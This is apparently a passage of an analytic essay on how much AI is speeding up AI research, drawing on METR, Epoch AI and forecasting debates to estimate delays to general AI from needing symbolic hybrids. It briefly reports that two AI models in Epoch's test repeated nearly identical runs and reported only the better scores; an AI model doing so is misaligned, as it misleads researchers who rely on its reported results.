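The best evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A small METR team studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

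Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the overall pace requires a much larger increase in researchers' output. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

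Better methods in turn depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, progress grows with the square root of each. She allows for methods improving two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times (2² to 3²) as much work with the same computing power. She raises her guess to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

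The estimate is much less certain than these calculations suggest. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

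Google's accounts differ on how much AI is speeding up AI research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report published in October, concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" and that humans remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the research. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the company's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in the weeks between, or AI may contribute a great deal without having raised the overall pace much. Kavukcuoglu's remark, made in an interview, is also weaker evidence than a formal assessment.

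None of this shows that AI can find the kind of new method a hybrid might need. Epoch AI, a research group, ran a closer test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked two AI models to invent a training method that would match one from a recent paper the models had not seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each of the two AI models had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, run the experiments and analyse the results.

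On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but only 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical runs and reported the better scores. The best of ten identical runs typically beats the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, even if the method has no effect. Researchers would have to check such results carefully, which would use up some of the time that AI saves.

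GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training, did not fully match the human method either. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. They stress that progress has been very fast, and one method is a small sample. But this result is more relevant to the hybrid than a general speed-up is, because the models had to find a method without being told where to look.

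The forum post *An apple picking model for AI R&D* suggests a similar division of labour. It discusses a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people have made the deeper contributions. One of these is Muon, a new way of updating a network's weights, which cut training time by 21% in October 2024. As an example of AI doing better than people, the post describes AI-written graphics-chip code that ran over 15% faster than the best human versions. Experts said its strategy was similar to the best humans' strategy, "but executed better". Finding a way for machines to form concepts in open-ended settings seems more like discovering Muon than improving that code, and is probably harder than either.

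The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were likewise better at engineering than at research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. These tests may therefore be a better guide to S than to C.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws a much stronger conclusion from METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that Anthropic is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers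 without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Several of their methods extend recent trends. One extends the improvement in AI's research judgement and reaches this point by the end of 2027, even without further acceleration. Another extends the speed-up that staff report in their own work and gives mid-2028. These trends already include the effect of any symbolic tools Anthropic uses, so the forecasts don't assume that neural networks are enough on their own, but they do assume that no missing component will stop the trend first.

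If such a researcher arrives, C could be much smaller, because the researcher would also work on the hybrid. But if AI needs the missing component to be that good at research, it cannot help much with finding that component. Demski answers that AI doesn't need every human ability to speed up research. It could do most of the programming and testing, which would leave people more time to think about new approaches. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the search for a hybrid is work that AI already does well.

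### Why a missing idea widens the forecast

A missing idea might bring general AI closer. One commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* argues that if LLMs lack something important, a smaller system that had it might compete with them, and powerful AI could arrive sooner than scaling trends suggest. The commenter thinks a missing idea mostly makes timelines more uncertain. A better method could need much less data or computing power, so laboratories could train more versions and find their mistakes sooner.

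The formula max(0, C − S) leaves this out because it assumes the hybrid doesn't affect the other work. Suppose instead that researchers find the hybrid after one year and it makes the remaining three years of other work go three times as fast. General AI then arrives after two years instead of four, a delay of minus two years. If the other two cases stay the same, the mean delay falls from 1.75 years to 0.60 × (−2) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 0.55 years. The possible outcomes now range from two years early to ten years late.

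People learn a language from far less text than LLMs need, which is some reason to take the early case seriously. The Tufts robot also trained much faster than the neural models, though only on one small task. But a more efficient method could be very hard to find, so its benefits don't make an early discovery more likely.

Marcus gave a similarly wide forecast in the interview with Hoffmann, saying a better idea "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more". That is a reasonable description of the uncertainty, but it doesn't support a confident claim that general AI is far off.

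Tsvi makes the best case for assigning more probability to a long delay. He thinks general intelligence probably requires several new ideas about algorithms. Evolution produced such ideas through an enormous search, and he sees no strong evidence that people have found most of them. In 2025 he gave less than a 4% chance that the current work of OpenAI and similar companies would produce general AI by 2030. He would spread his forecast over a long period because nobody knows how many ideas are missing.

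He accepts that AI can speed up research, but doubts that it will more than about double the speed of the search for deep ideas. Such ideas depend on long familiarity with a problem, and most researchers never have a deep idea. He also thinks laboratories are working on other things, and questions the use of doing those three times as fast. In the formula, AI would then reduce S but hardly change C.

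Demski, who put the chance of general AI by 2030 at around 60%, replies that if one remedy for a weakness fails, researchers can try another. He also thinks some of the weaknesses of LLMs may come from their size or training, since larger models tend to learn more from the same amount of data. Tsvi answers that a system can get better at more and more tasks without getting much better at having new ideas.

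Events have weakened part of Tsvi's case. He cited LLMs' poor performance on new and creative tasks as evidence that they lacked something important, but AI has since produced major mathematical proofs. He could reply, as he argued at the time, that when an AI does something impressive, people should conclude partly that it is more intelligent than they thought and partly that the task required less general intelligence than they thought. This is fair, but it gets harder to maintain as AI succeeds at more of these tasks.

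His argument is still a good reason not to be confident in a short timeline, particularly for work with slow feedback and no settled concepts. In the invented example, it means giving more weight to the 14-year case. If the probability of that case rises from 0.15 to 0.30 and that of the one-year case falls to 0.45, the mean delay when the work is done in parallel increases from 1.75 to 3.25 years, and the median from zero to one year.

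Demski also thinks a long delay could get longer, because the current pace of growth in computing investment will be very hard to maintain beyond 2030. If the missing idea comes after that, researchers may have less new computing power to develop it. The parallel formula would then underestimate the delay, because it treats each year of research as equally productive.

A rough estimate depends on the kind of hybrid needed. If an LLM with tools is enough, the delay is zero. If the tools need to be more reliable, the delay is probably between zero and two years, because laboratories are already working on this and it also improves their products. If a system must form its own explicit symbolic models in open-ended settings, a delay of ten years or more is possible, though progress in 2026 makes that less likely than it seemed in 2020. No current method can reliably estimate the probability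 of such a delay.

Even a wait of that length might not be a delay caused by needing symbols, because a purely neural system may need the same missing ideas. If finding them takes 14 years with or without symbols, both C and S include those years, so general AI is 14 years away but needing a hybrid adds no delay.
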